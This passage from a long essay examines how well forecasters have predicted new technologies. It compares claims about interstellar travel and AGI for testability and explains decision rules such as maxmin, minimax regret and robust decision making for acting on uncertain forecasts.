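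In a later review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead and concluded that they provide little evidence of how well people can forecast that far out. Most of the old forecasts were imprecise and lacked probabilities, and it was hard to tell how difficult the forecasts had been or how seriously the forecasters had tried.

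### Errors in both directions

Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) collects cases of experts wrongly calling something impossible. At about the time of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that he considered it as good as proved that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. Richard Woolley called space travel "utter bilge" when he became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1956, the year before the first satellite.

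Clarke used the term "failure of nerve" for cases in which people have the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton. In Tsiolkovskiy's equation, the fuel needed grows exponentially as the assumed exhaust speed falls, so assumptions too pessimistic by a factor of about three are enough to produce an error this large.

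Clarke used the term "failure of imagination" for errors made when the important facts are still unknown. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of, and about 25 years later physicists began to work this out from starlight. A forecaster can avoid a failure of nerve by checking the calculation, but Comte had no calculation to check. Clarke chose his examples because they were spectacular and didn't count the experts who correctly dismissed an invention, so his collection shows that such errors happen, but not how often.

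AI researchers made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He and Allen Newell had also said in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig got the chess date right in their 1995 textbook, though only two years ahead, by plotting the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and extending the line to 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an exception among AI forecasts, perhaps because chess has a widely accepted measure of skill.

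More recently, skilled forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups also underestimated AI's performance on three written tests. Over all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on such tests.

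The same people were too optimistic about other technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram, respectively, but it cost $7.50. If forecasters had corrected for this optimism by pushing all their dates later, their AI forecasts would have been even worse.

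People who expect very fast progress in AI have made errors too. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of the near future. It estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. It judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. The project deserves credit for making predictions it could grade, but its own staff decided what counted as "on schedule".

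### What the record says about a technology with no known path

Kahn and Wiener's best-rated predictions concerned computers in business, cheap worldwide communication, satellite broadcasting and lasers. Engineers had already built computers, communications satellites and lasers by 1967, so these forecasts were mainly about improvement and wider use. Two of the four worst-rated predictions concerned human hibernation, which nobody knew how to induce. The contrast suggests that forecasts do worse when nobody knows how to achieve what they predict, but the evidence is only the best and worst predictions on one list. Another of the worst four concerned the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, which engineers knew how to do but governments abandoned.

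A proper test would need a large collection of forecasts about technologies that nobody knew how to build at the time, each with a probability and a deadline. It would have to include the technologies that never arrived, which people tend to forget. None of these studies has such a collection, so we can't use them to work out how often such technologies arrive when forecasters give them a 30 per cent chance, or whether one person's 5 per cent for a crewed starship is better than another's 0.1 per cent.

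The record is more useful for judging forecasters. Kahn and Wiener were more than 83 per cent confident but right less than half the time, which is good reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain about a date. An expert's date for AGI deserves little extra weight unless the expert has a record of specific predictions. Where there is a trend to extend, a forecaster who expects to be more accurate than a simple extrapolation should explain why.

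More of the 2022 tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent. If he has, the experts will have been clearly less wrong, with a Brier score of 0.83 against the superforecasters' 0.98. If he hasn't, the experts' 0.0081 and the superforecasters' 0.0001 will be too close to show which group understood the path to AGI better.

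## What the comparison with interstellar travel shows

The question about Bostrom will have an answer in 2030 because the tournament's organisers gave it a deadline. Many claims about future technology have no deadline. Some critics of AI forecasting compare predictions of advanced AI with predictions of starships or alien visitors, and conclude that nobody can test the AI predictions in time for the result to be useful. The comparison is fair to only some claims about AI.

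### Claims that can fail

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which appeared in German in 1934, Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim has to rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. Claims about future technology differ in what they rule out:

- *"People will travel to another star some day."* A single arrival would confirm this, but no number of failures could refute it, because there is always more time.
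- *"People will never travel to another star."* An arrival would refute this, but nothing could confirm it.
- *"People will travel to another star by 2100."* Everyone will know the answer soon after 2100, but most of today's adults will be dead by then.

Popper stated scientific laws in the same form as the "never" claim. The conservation of energy, for example, implies that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, and one working machine would refute the law. He classed open-ended claims that something exists as unfalsifiable, because nobody can search all of space and time. Such claims become testable if they name a place and a period to search, and a deadline makes a forecast testable in the same way.

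Probabilities are harder to refute. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, so even that result doesn't contradict the claim that the coin is fair. Popper accepted that no observation strictly refutes a statement of probability. He proposed a methodological rule that scientists should reject a probability if they can repeatedly produce results that it makes extremely unlikely. Someone who doubts that the coin is fair can apply this rule by tossing it another thousand times.

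The first AGI can arrive only once, so if a forecaster gives it a 30 per cent chance by 2040, neither outcome will show that the figure was wrong. Even the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025 can say that events with that probability should happen about one time in 43. Scoring rules partly solve this problem by grading many forecasts together. A forecaster who says 99 per cent takes a bigger risk, because if the event doesn't happen, that alone is strong evidence against the figure.

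### The argument from comparison

The argument from starships to AI goes as follows:

1. Known physics allows people to travel to other stars, but nobody has found a feasible path.
2. A believer can answer every failure by saying that the necessary discovery has not come yet, and nothing we observe in our lifetimes will prove the believer wrong.
3. Advanced AI also depends on discoveries that nobody has made.
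4. Predictions of advanced AI are therefore unfalsifiable in practice too. Evidence could refute them in principle, but it won't be available in time to matter.

Advocates of interstellar travel have made claims of this kind. *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019) dates the first academic paper on the subject to 1952. In that paper, L. R. Shepherd saw no fundamental reason why human communities could not travel to planets of nearby stars. In the 1970s, members of the British Interplanetary Society designed an interstellar craft called Daedalus to prove that such flight was possible. They concluded in 1984 that it was feasible, though nobody had built any part of the craft.

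The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the argument more generally in a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review. He imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who knew nothing about electric circuits. Newton might not guess that the phone needs recharging, and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks concluded that when a technology is far enough beyond ours, we don't know its limits, and anything people say about it is "no longer falsifiable". He often met this problem in debates about AGI, when people told him he didn't understand how powerful it would be. He replied that this was no argument, because nobody knew whether AGI could even exist.

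Brooks is right that claims that an AGI could overcome any obstacle can't be refuted. If a critic names something it couldn't do, a believer can always answer that a cleverer machine would find a way. But we can still predict some things about a technology far beyond ours. Newton could have predicted how fast a smartphone would fall. We don't know how to build a starship, but we know it can't reach the nearest star in less than four years. Brooks's essay also contains a prediction that anyone will be able to check by 2037 by counting workers. He had read that robots would reduce the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years, and he called this ludicrous because no robots were doing those jobs.

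In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare forecasts of extinction by AI with forecasts of aliens landing on Earth. If they announced an 80 per cent chance of a landing in the next ten years, they write, people would ask for their evidence before taking it seriously. They then imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts a landing within a year. That record wouldn't persuade them, because the two subjects are too different, and they think the same applies to forecasts of extinction by AI.

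Anyone could refute the forecast of a landing by waiting, so the example shows that a testable claim can still lack evidence. Shepherd's claim rested on sound physics, but no observation could refute it. A critic who dismisses a forecast of AGI should therefore say whether it lacks evidence or can't be tested.

### The physics of reaching another star

Voyager 1, the fastest craft now leaving the solar system, would need 77,000 years to reach the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, if it were heading that way. The astronomer Bailer-Jones calculates in *Interstellar Travel* (2026) that a probe would have to go 1,500 times faster, at 8.5 per cent of the speed of light, to make the 4.25-light-year journey in 50 years.

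At a tenth of light speed the journey takes about 42 years, and each kilogram of the ship carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy. China's Three Gorges Dam would need more than five and a half hours at full power to supply that much. A crewed ship might weigh 1,000 tonnes, a little more than twice as much as the International Space Station. Its kinetic energy would be about nine-tenths of all the energy humanity produced in 2007, based on the total in Millis (2011), *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions*.

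A rocket also has to accelerate the fuel it hasn't burned yet. By Tsiolkovsky's equation, its mass with fuel divided by its mass without fuel must be e^(V/u), where V is the final speed and u is the exhaust speed. Hydrogen burning with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km per second, according to the Initiative for Interstellar Studies. To reach 30,000 km per second, a tenth of light speed, the ratio would have to be about 10²⁹⁰⁰. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no improvement in chemical rockets will get them to that speed.

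With an exhaust speed of 10,000 km per second, the ratio falls to 20, or about 400 if the ship also has to stop. In *Interstellar Transport* (1968), Freeman Dyson thought a ship driven by hydrogen bombs might achieve exhaust speeds of 750 to 15,000 km per second. In his more optimistic design, 300,000 bombs would explode behind the ship, one every three seconds for ten days, and shock absorbers would soften each push. The ship could reach many nearby stars within a few centuries.

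Dyson was partly answering the physicist Edward Purcell, who had said in 1960 that talk of travelling around the universe in space suits belonged "on the cereal box". Dyson agreed with Purcell's calculation, which showed that nobody could make a round trip to another star in about ten years but did not rule out a one-way trip lasting centuries.

Bailer-Jones lists other engineering problems, which are protecting the craft from high-speed particles, steering without help from Earth, finding power far from any star and sending data home. He writes about uncrewed probes, and a crew would also need air, food and shelter for decades. He is confident that engineers can solve the problems of an uncrewed mission because physics allows it, but he leaves others to judge whether society will want to pay for one.

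These calculations already refute some claims about the future. No chemical rocket will carry people to another star within a lifetime. To arrive by 2036, a crewed ship would need to leave now at over 40 per cent of light speed, so we can dismiss the 7.5 per cent chance that the rule of succession gives.

### Breakthrough Starshot

A spacecraft can avoid carrying fuel if somebody pushes it from home. In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner pledged $100 million to Breakthrough Starshot, a project to do this with lasers. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes the design. A 100-gigawatt array of lasers on Earth would shine on a reflective sail four metres wide that weighed about a gram. After ten minutes the sail and its tiny probe would be moving at 20 per cent of light speed, and about two decades later they would pass Proxima. They couldn't stop,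 and would spend less than an hour and a half closer to the star than the Earth is to the Sun.

Researchers have combined tens of lasers in a laboratory, but the array would need far more. It would also have to make millions of adjustments every second to correct for atmospheric turbulence. The sail would need to be metres across, but engineers have assembled the leading material only in pieces millimetres across. The physicist Kelvin Long, who joined the project early, calls sending a signal home the "elephant in the room". He also says that the price of laser power has to fall from about $100 per watt to between one and five cents. At $100 per watt, a 100-gigawatt array would cost $10 trillion.

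Milner had hoped to launch within twenty years. Long now thinks 30 or 40 years is more likely. The project's director, Pete Worden, told Scientific American that it was on hold and that he was trying to pass parts of it to others. Scientists described confusion about its status, and one insider said the project had paid out far less than $100 million.

James Benford, who led work on the sail, disputes the magazine's account in *Starshot Is a Success, Part I* (2026). He says the project's leaders paused it in 2024 to reorganise and look for wider support, and have not cancelled it. He rejects the $4.5 million figure that he attributes to the article and estimates the spending at $25 million. He considers the first phase a success because its purpose was to look for problems that would make the mission impossible, and researchers found credible solutions to the main ones. He puts the results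 at the second of nine levels of technological readiness, which means engineers have worked out the concept but still have to verify it by experiment.

Looking for fatal problems was a real test because the researchers might have found one. But finding none on paper is weak evidence that the system would work. Benford took part in the project for eight years, so he has a stake in calling it a success, but he is right that a pause doesn't show the idea is impossible. If no sail launches by 2040, the original schedule will have been wrong, but laser sails could still work.

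### When to leave

Anyone who builds a slow starship risks being overtaken by people who leave later in a faster one. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when the risk disappears. Let *d* be the distance, *v* today's top speed and *r* its annual growth rate. A ship that leaves after *t* years takes (*d*/*v*)e^(−*rt*) years to get there, so it arrives *t* + (*d*/*v*)e^(−*rt*) years from now. The best *t* minimizes this total.

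1. Waiting another year delays the launch by a year, but shortens the journey by about *r* times its length.
2. Waiting therefore pays as long as the journey would take more than 1/*r* years.
3. The best time to leave is when the journey takes exactly 1/*r* years, which happens after (1/*r*) × ln(*rd*/*v*) years.
4. Adding the journey gives the earliest possible arrival, (1/*r*) × (1 + ln(*rd*/*v*)) years from now.

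Starting from Voyager 1's speed, *d*/*v* for Proxima is 77,000 years.

| Yearly growth in speed | Wait | Journey | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 500 years | 71 years | 570 years from now |
| 3% | 260 years | 33 years | 290 years from now |
| 4.72% | 175 years | 21 years | 195 years from now |

The 1.4 per cent figure is Kennedy's. His example was a journey of six light years to Barnard's Star. According to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), he recommended waiting about 635 years and then travelling for 145. By the formula, a 145-year journey corresponds to speeds growing by only 0.7 per cent a year. His 1.4 per cent may refer to growth in energy, which has to grow twice as fast as speed.

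The 4.72 per cent comes from Heller (2017), *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*. Heller calculated it from two speeds, about a metre per second for a steam locomotive in 1804 and 17 km per second for Voyager 1 in 2015. He did not claim that the growth would continue, and it had already stopped. Voyager 1 reached roughly its present speed after passing Saturn in 1980, and nobody has launched anything that is leaving the solar system faster. If the record had kept growing at 4.72 per cent a year since then, it would now be more than eight times higher.

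No one alive will see the predicted arrival date pass, and it moves a year later for every year that speeds stay the same. Someone who used the calculation in 1980 with growth of 1.4 per cent would have expected an arrival in about 2550. Today it gives about 2596, and if speeds are still the same in 2076, it will give 2646. The growth rate, however, is easy to test, and all three rates in the table have been wrong for 46 years.

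Kennedy argued that sudden breakthroughs rarely change the overall rate of growth, so travellers shouldn't wait for one. Some readers of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, objected when it discussed his paper. One expected technology to double every two years or so by 2025 and every few weeks by 2030, but didn't say what would double. Another pointed out that if everybody waits for faster machines, nobody pays for the slower ones that engineers learn from. This is a good objection, because the growth rate then depends on whether people follow the advice. Brooks gives the $400 iPod as an example of a trend that stopped for lack of demand. Its storage rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007, which would have led to 160,000 by 2017. Once the device could hold anybody's music collection, people had little reason to pay for more. Similarly, nobody has needed to pay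 for a probe that leaves the solar system faster than Voyager 1.

Other forecasters have extrapolated trends in money or energy. Dyson estimated that his ship would cost about $100 billion, far too much in 1968. If the economy kept growing by 4 per cent a year, it would be a thousand times larger in about 200 years, and the ship would then seem no more expensive than a $100 million Moon rocket did to his readers. He predicted that the first interstellar voyages would begin around then, "barring a catastrophe". The American economy has since grown by closer to 3 per cent a year, a rate at which a thousandfold increase takes about 230 years, so readers can already correct part of the forecast.

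Millis estimated when humanity would produce enough energy for a starship. He assumed that it would devote the same share of its energy to the starship as the United States had devoted to the Space Shuttle in the year when that share was highest. World energy production had grown by an average of 1.89 per cent a year, but the rate had varied widely. His central date for a colony ship was 2196, with a range from 2106 to 4220. For a ten-tonne probe that would stop at Alpha Centauri, it was 2463, with a range from 2247 to 7343.

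Millis noticed that three forecasts made by different methods, Dyson's in 1968, Brice Cassenti's in 1982 and his own in 2010, all put the first mission about two centuries away. This could mean that the methods confirm each other, or that forecasters tend to put the mission two centuries away no matter when they make the forecast. The forecasts also describe different events. Dyson meant a voyage to another star, while Millis's colony ship only has to escape the Sun's gravity and has no destination. If Millis had required the ship to arrive somewhere within a human lifetime, his date would have been centuries later.

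### How advanced AI differs

The human brain shows that AGI is possible, while the argument that a crewed starship is possible relies on calculation. A forecaster who gives a date for either also needs evidence of progress, and the two technologies differ most in that evidence. The speed record for leaving the solar system has stood since 1980, but some AI tests have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about a year.

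A forecast that AI would still be failing ARC-AGI-3 and the top tier of FrontierMath at the end of 2026 would already be wrong. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath's top tier to be extremely hard for AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems.

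Forecasters of AI therefore have an unusual problem, because AI can improve beyond what their tests can measure. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI model can complete half the time. This was three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that it can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its present tasks. "AI will complete week-long tasks by 2028" is a clear prediction, but somebody has to write and time enough week-long tasks before anyone can check it.

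Shifting definitions also cause more trouble in forecasting AI than in forecasting interstellar travel. People can argue for years about whether a system counts as AGI, whereas a ship entering orbit around another star is a clear-cut event.

AI can also speed up its own development, for instance by writing the programs researchers use to train the next system, whereas a starship can't do much to speed up the next one until it arrives. This feedback makes AI trends harder to extrapolate because they may accelerate, but forecasters can check for that acceleration within a year or two. The AI Futures Project did an early check of this kind when it graded *AI 2027*, whose scenario depends on such feedback. If AI progress accelerates, starships might come sooner too, which is why Epoch AI wants someone to estimate how long AI workers would take to build an interstellar probe.

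### Whether milestones measure distance

A sceptic can reply that none of these results shows how close AGI is. Brooks argued in 2017 that when people see a system perform a task, they wrongly assume it knows everything a person who could do that task would know. At the time, a program could label a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park, but couldn't say what shape a frisbee is or whether a person could eat one. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without bringing AGI visibly closer.

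A technology can improve greatly without leading to a more ambitious goal. Doubling the exhaust speed of chemical rockets would break every record, but to reach a tenth of light speed, a rocket would still need a fuelled mass about 10¹⁴⁵⁰ times its empty mass. There has been hardly any progress toward starships for decades, but physicists can calculate what one needs, so we know how far there is to go. Nobody can make the same calculation for AGI, so we don't know how much further AI has to go, even though it is advancing rapidly.

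Some of the recent scores also support the sceptic's caution. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but on the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with different supporting software, which used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, had to address errors in 42 per cent of the benchmark's problems.

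But sceptics can make their own position impossible to refute if they decide after each success that the test didn't measure intelligence. Today's leading models can answer Brooks's questions about frisbees. A sceptic who still thinks AGI is distant should name a result that would change their mind. Brooks has done something similar since 2018, publishing dated predictions about AI, robots and space travel and grading them every January.

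His older writing shows how much a date matters. In *AI: Great Expectations* (Brooks, 1988), he mocked Edmund Berkeley, who in 1949 had imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. He also mocked a Stanford professor for predicting in 1962 that people would soon program computers by talking to neural networks in English, making programming obsolete by 1963. In a 2025 commentary, Brooks accepts that the stenographers and translators now exist and that people do get programs from neural networks by asking in English. He also admits exaggerating what the professor, Bernard Widrow, wrote. The prediction as Brooks told it missed its 1963 deadline but came true about sixty years later.

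Brooks still thinks that neither man had a good reason for his prediction, which is a fair judgement of their evidence. Berkeley based his on how fast computers could multiply, but the machines that now translate are vastly faster and depend on decades of research that he could not have foreseen. An undated prediction can therefore come true without showing that the person who made it knew anything about how it would happen.

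### Which claims nobody can test in time

The argument from comparison fails as a claim about whole technologies, because people make testable and untestable predictions about both.

| Claim | What could refute it | Why it is hard to test |
|---|---|---|
| People will reach another star some day | Nothing | It has no deadline |
| A ship with a living person aboard will enter orbit around another star before 2200 | The absence of a fast enough ship on its way by the 2190s, and probably much sooner | The journey takes decades and nobody has a suitable engine |
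| A laser sail will leave for Proxima by 2065 | Laser prices that stop falling, failed sail tests, or no launch | It isn't, though the final answer is decades away |
| AGI will arrive eventually | Nothing | It has no deadline or definition |
| By 2040 AI will outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | One such occupation in which it doesn't | Some decisions can't wait until 2040 |
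| A superintelligence could get round any obstacle | Nothing before one exists, and perhaps nothing afterwards | It has no stated limit |

The claims that nothing can refute are badly worded. Anyone can fix them by replacing "some day" and "eventually" with a date, and "any obstacle" with a list of particular obstacles. The claim about a crewed starship is already well worded, but in practice it cannot be falsified within the lifetimes of most people alive today, because the technology is so far from working and the journey is so long.

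The claim about 2040 is harder to classify, because what counts as "in time" depends on the decision. A student choosing a career can watch which occupations AI masters over the next few years and change course, but a government deciding in 2027 whether to restrict the training of new systems can't wait to see whether the claim is true. Nearer milestones give the government some evidence, but the sceptic's objection applies to them, because nobody has shown how much closer passing one test brings us to AGI. The government may therefore be unable to falsify even a precise forecast before it has to decide.

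Forecasts of extinction are also unusual because nobody could ever confirm them, although anyone alive in 2101 could refute the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2100. For the same reason, nobody could ever see a refutation of the claim that AI will never kill everyone. People on both sides can still say what they expect to observe sooner. But when sceptics and concerned experts looked in 2023 for observations that could narrow their disagreement, they expected even one of their best to narrow it only slightly.

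## Choosing what to do when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Governments often have to act on a forecast years before anyone can test it. The standard method is to multiply the loss from each possible outcome of a plan by its probability, add up the results and choose the plan with the lowest total. For a technology that nobody yet knows how to build, the forecaster may only be able to give a wide range for each probability. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need only a range, or no probabilities at all, and policy analysts look for plans that do tolerably well in many different futures.

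### An invented example

Suppose a government expects a disruptive technology to arrive either early or late. It can prepare fully now, prepare in stages, or wait. The invented costs below, in billions of dollars, cover the preparations and any damage they fail to prevent. The probability of early arrival is *p*.

| Plan | Cost if early | Cost if late | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 30 | 10 | 10 + 20*p* |
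| Staged preparation | 48 | 3 | 3 + 45*p* |
| Waiting | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |

1. Waiting is cheaper than staging if 100*p* is less than 3 + 45*p*, which means *p* is below 3/55, or about 5.5 per cent.
2. Staging is cheaper than full preparation if 3 + 45*p* is less than 10 + 20*p*, which means *p* is below 7/25, or 28 per cent.
3. Expected cost therefore favours waiting below 5.5 per cent, staging from there to 28 per cent, and full preparation above that.

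If the forecaster puts *p* between 2 and 20 per cent, full preparation isn't the cheapest plan anywhere in that range. The government only has to choose between waiting and staging, so it should pay for more research only if the results could show whether *p* is above or below 5.5 per cent. Some wide ranges matter little. Hardly any decision a government makes today depends on whether a crewed ship's chance of reaching another star by 2200 is 0.1 or 10 per cent.

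### Planning for the worst probability in the range

In 1989 the economic theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler set out a rule called maxmin expected utility. A person following it finds each plan's worst expected result across the range of probabilities, then chooses the plan whose worst result is best. In the example, early arrival is the more expensive outcome for every plan, so the worst case is always the highest probability of early arrival, 20 per cent. At that probability the expected costs are 14 for full preparation, 12 for staging and 20 for waiting, so a person following the rule would choose staging.

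Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they had a set of probabilities and followed this rule, much as Savage had proved for a single probability. Two of the conditions set their theory apart:

- *Uncertainty aversion.* Someone who likes two options equally must be at least as happy to let a coin toss choose between them. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black might have no chance of winning, and neither might a bet on yellow. If a fair coin decides which of the two colours to bet on, the chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the mix.
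- *Certainty independence.* Mixing two options with the same sure result must not change which one the person prefers. Standard theory demands this for mixing with any option, sure or not.

The rule also produces the choices Ellsberg's players commonly made, because in each pair they took the bet whose lowest possible chance of winning was higher.

The main objection is that the rule can ignore most of the range. A forecaster who says "19 to 20 per cent" and one who says "0 to 20 per cent" would get the same advice here, although the second has more reason to fear wasting the money. Raising the top of the range from 20 to 30 per cent would switch the choice to full preparation. The decision therefore depends on a number that the forecaster has to set by judgement.

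If the forecaster can't exclude any probability, the rule compares only the worst outcomes. It selects full preparation, whose worst cost is 30, against 48 for staging and 100 for waiting. A central objection to this version, described by Puppe and Schlag (2006), is that it concentrates on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. Suppose an adviser adds a third outcome, in which the technology arrives in a form so unexpected that no preparations help, and does 120 of damage. Waiting then costs 120, staging 123 and full preparation 130. The rule now selects waiting because it costs slightly less in a disaster that no plan could prevent.

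Puppe and Schlag found that when every payoff in some states is lower than every payoff in the others, as here, a person can ignore the bad states without breaking the axioms that usually justify the rule. Limiting the range of probabilities would also help. If the hopeless outcome has at most a 5 per cent chance, it adds at most 6 to the expected cost of each plan, and staging is still the best plan.

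### Minimising regret

In 1951 Savage suggested comparing plans by their regrets instead of their losses. A plan's regret for a given outcome is the difference between its loss and the loss of the best plan for that outcome. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation | 0 | 10 | 10 |
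| Staged preparation | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| Waiting | 70 | 0 | 70 |

This time the government would choose full preparation, even though it isn't the cheapest plan for any probability the forecaster considers possible. This happens because the table contains no probabilities, so early arrival counts as much as late arrival. If the government instead calculates regrets from expected costs over the range of 2 to 20 per cent, the largest are 8.4 for full preparation, 1.9 for staging and 8 for waiting, so it would choose staging. The two rules give different results here because only Gilboa and Schmeidler's uses the forecaster's range.

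Savage preferred minimax regret because someone who compares only worst cases may ignore even extensive evidence, an objection recounted in Sadler (2015), *Minimax and the value of information*. Suppose a study costing 1 would reveal for certain whether the technology will arrive early. A government that bought the study would pay 31 in total if the answer was "early" and 1 if it was "late". Someone comparing worst outcomes would turn the study down, because full preparation without it never costs more than 30. Someone minimizing the largest regret would buy it, because its largest regret is 1. According to Sadler, however, Giovanni Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw.

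A more common objection is that adding an option the rule rejects can change which of the other options it picks. Suppose the government could also gamble on late arrival by selling its emergency equipment, which would earn 10 if the technology came late and cost 120 if it came early. This plan's largest regret is 90, so the rule rejects it. But the best possible result of late arrival is now a gain of 10, which adds 10 to every other plan's regret if the technology comes late. The largest regret rises to 20 for full preparation but stays at 18 for staging, so the government switches from full preparation to staging.

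Adding an outcome can have the same effect. Suppose the technology might arrive late and prove very useful, but the rules introduced under full preparation would delay its use. The loss is then 35 for full preparation, 8 for staging and zero for waiting. With this outcome included, the largest regret for full preparation is 35, and staging is again the preferred option.

Both rules therefore give a good deal of influence to whoever writes the list of outcomes. A forecaster can apply them without exact probabilities but needs a complete list, which the forecaster of an unprecedented technology doesn't have either.

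### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method in which analysts improve plans as well as choose among them.

1. The people responsible for the decision propose some plans and say what would count as failure.
2. Analysts list the uncertain factors and build a computer model that calculates how each plan would turn out under any combination of them.
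3. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations without assigning probabilities.
4. They search the results for the conditions that best separate failures from successes.
5. They change the plan to cope with those conditions, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a response to it, and run it again.
6. The decision-makers compare the improved plans and ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a more expensive one.

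Probability is used only at the end, as a threshold like the 5.5 per cent in the example. People who disagree about whether the chance of a failure is 10 or 20 per cent can still agree on a plan if the threshold is 5 per cent.

The US Bureau of Reclamation used the method, with RAND's help, in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. Analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate, to make 23,508 futures. One kind of failure they looked for was the surface of Lake Mead, the country's largest reservoir, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. Under existing management, this happened mainly in futures where the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and less than 13 million in the driest eight years.

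The flow had averaged about 15 million acre-feet over the previous century, so the system could fail without a dramatic change in climate. The planners had received more than 150 suggestions and assembled four packages of measures, including water conservation, reuse and desalination, which they ran through the model as well. The packages made failures rarer but didn't eliminate them, and would cost billions of dollars a year by 2060.

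The government in the example could use the method to improve its staged plan, which does badly when the technology arrives early. Suppose analysts find that most of the 48 comes from buying equipment in an emergency. Signing contracts in advance would reduce the plan's cost from 48 to 36 if the technology came early, and raise it from 3 to 4 if it came late. With a 20 per cent probability of early arrival, the revised plan has an expected cost of 10.4. Its largest regret is 6, so it is now the best plan under both the maxmin rule and the regret rule. Real problems won't always have such a convenient solution, but looking for one takes little effort and is worth doing before arguing about which rule is right.

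Robust decision making doesn't remove the problem of unlisted futures. The 23,508 futures for the Colorado came from varying three things, so none of them included a dam collapsing or the states abandoning their water-sharing agreement, and more runs of the model would not have added either. A plan that survives severe drought may still help if the water runs low for a reason nobody listed, because the reservoir level matters more than the cause. But it might not help at all against other kinds of failure.

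The share of futures in which a plan fails depends on which futures the analysts chose to include, so it is also not the probability that the plan will fail. If they add more dry years, the same plan will fail more often. For AI, analysts would first need a model that links, for example, the pace of progress to its effects on jobs and security, and experts disagree about those links too.

### Hedging over the arrival date of AI

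Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, applies similar reasoning to his own very wide range of dates for transformative AI. He warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to pick a favourite date from the credible range and act as if it were certain. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date becomes clear, when only hasty and blunt responses may be left.

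Ord recommends hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability would justify, because we would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments and universities hedge too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far, from hedging to betting on an early date. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may be in the lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. He would therefore like some people to work on plans that don't depend on today's leaders or technology.

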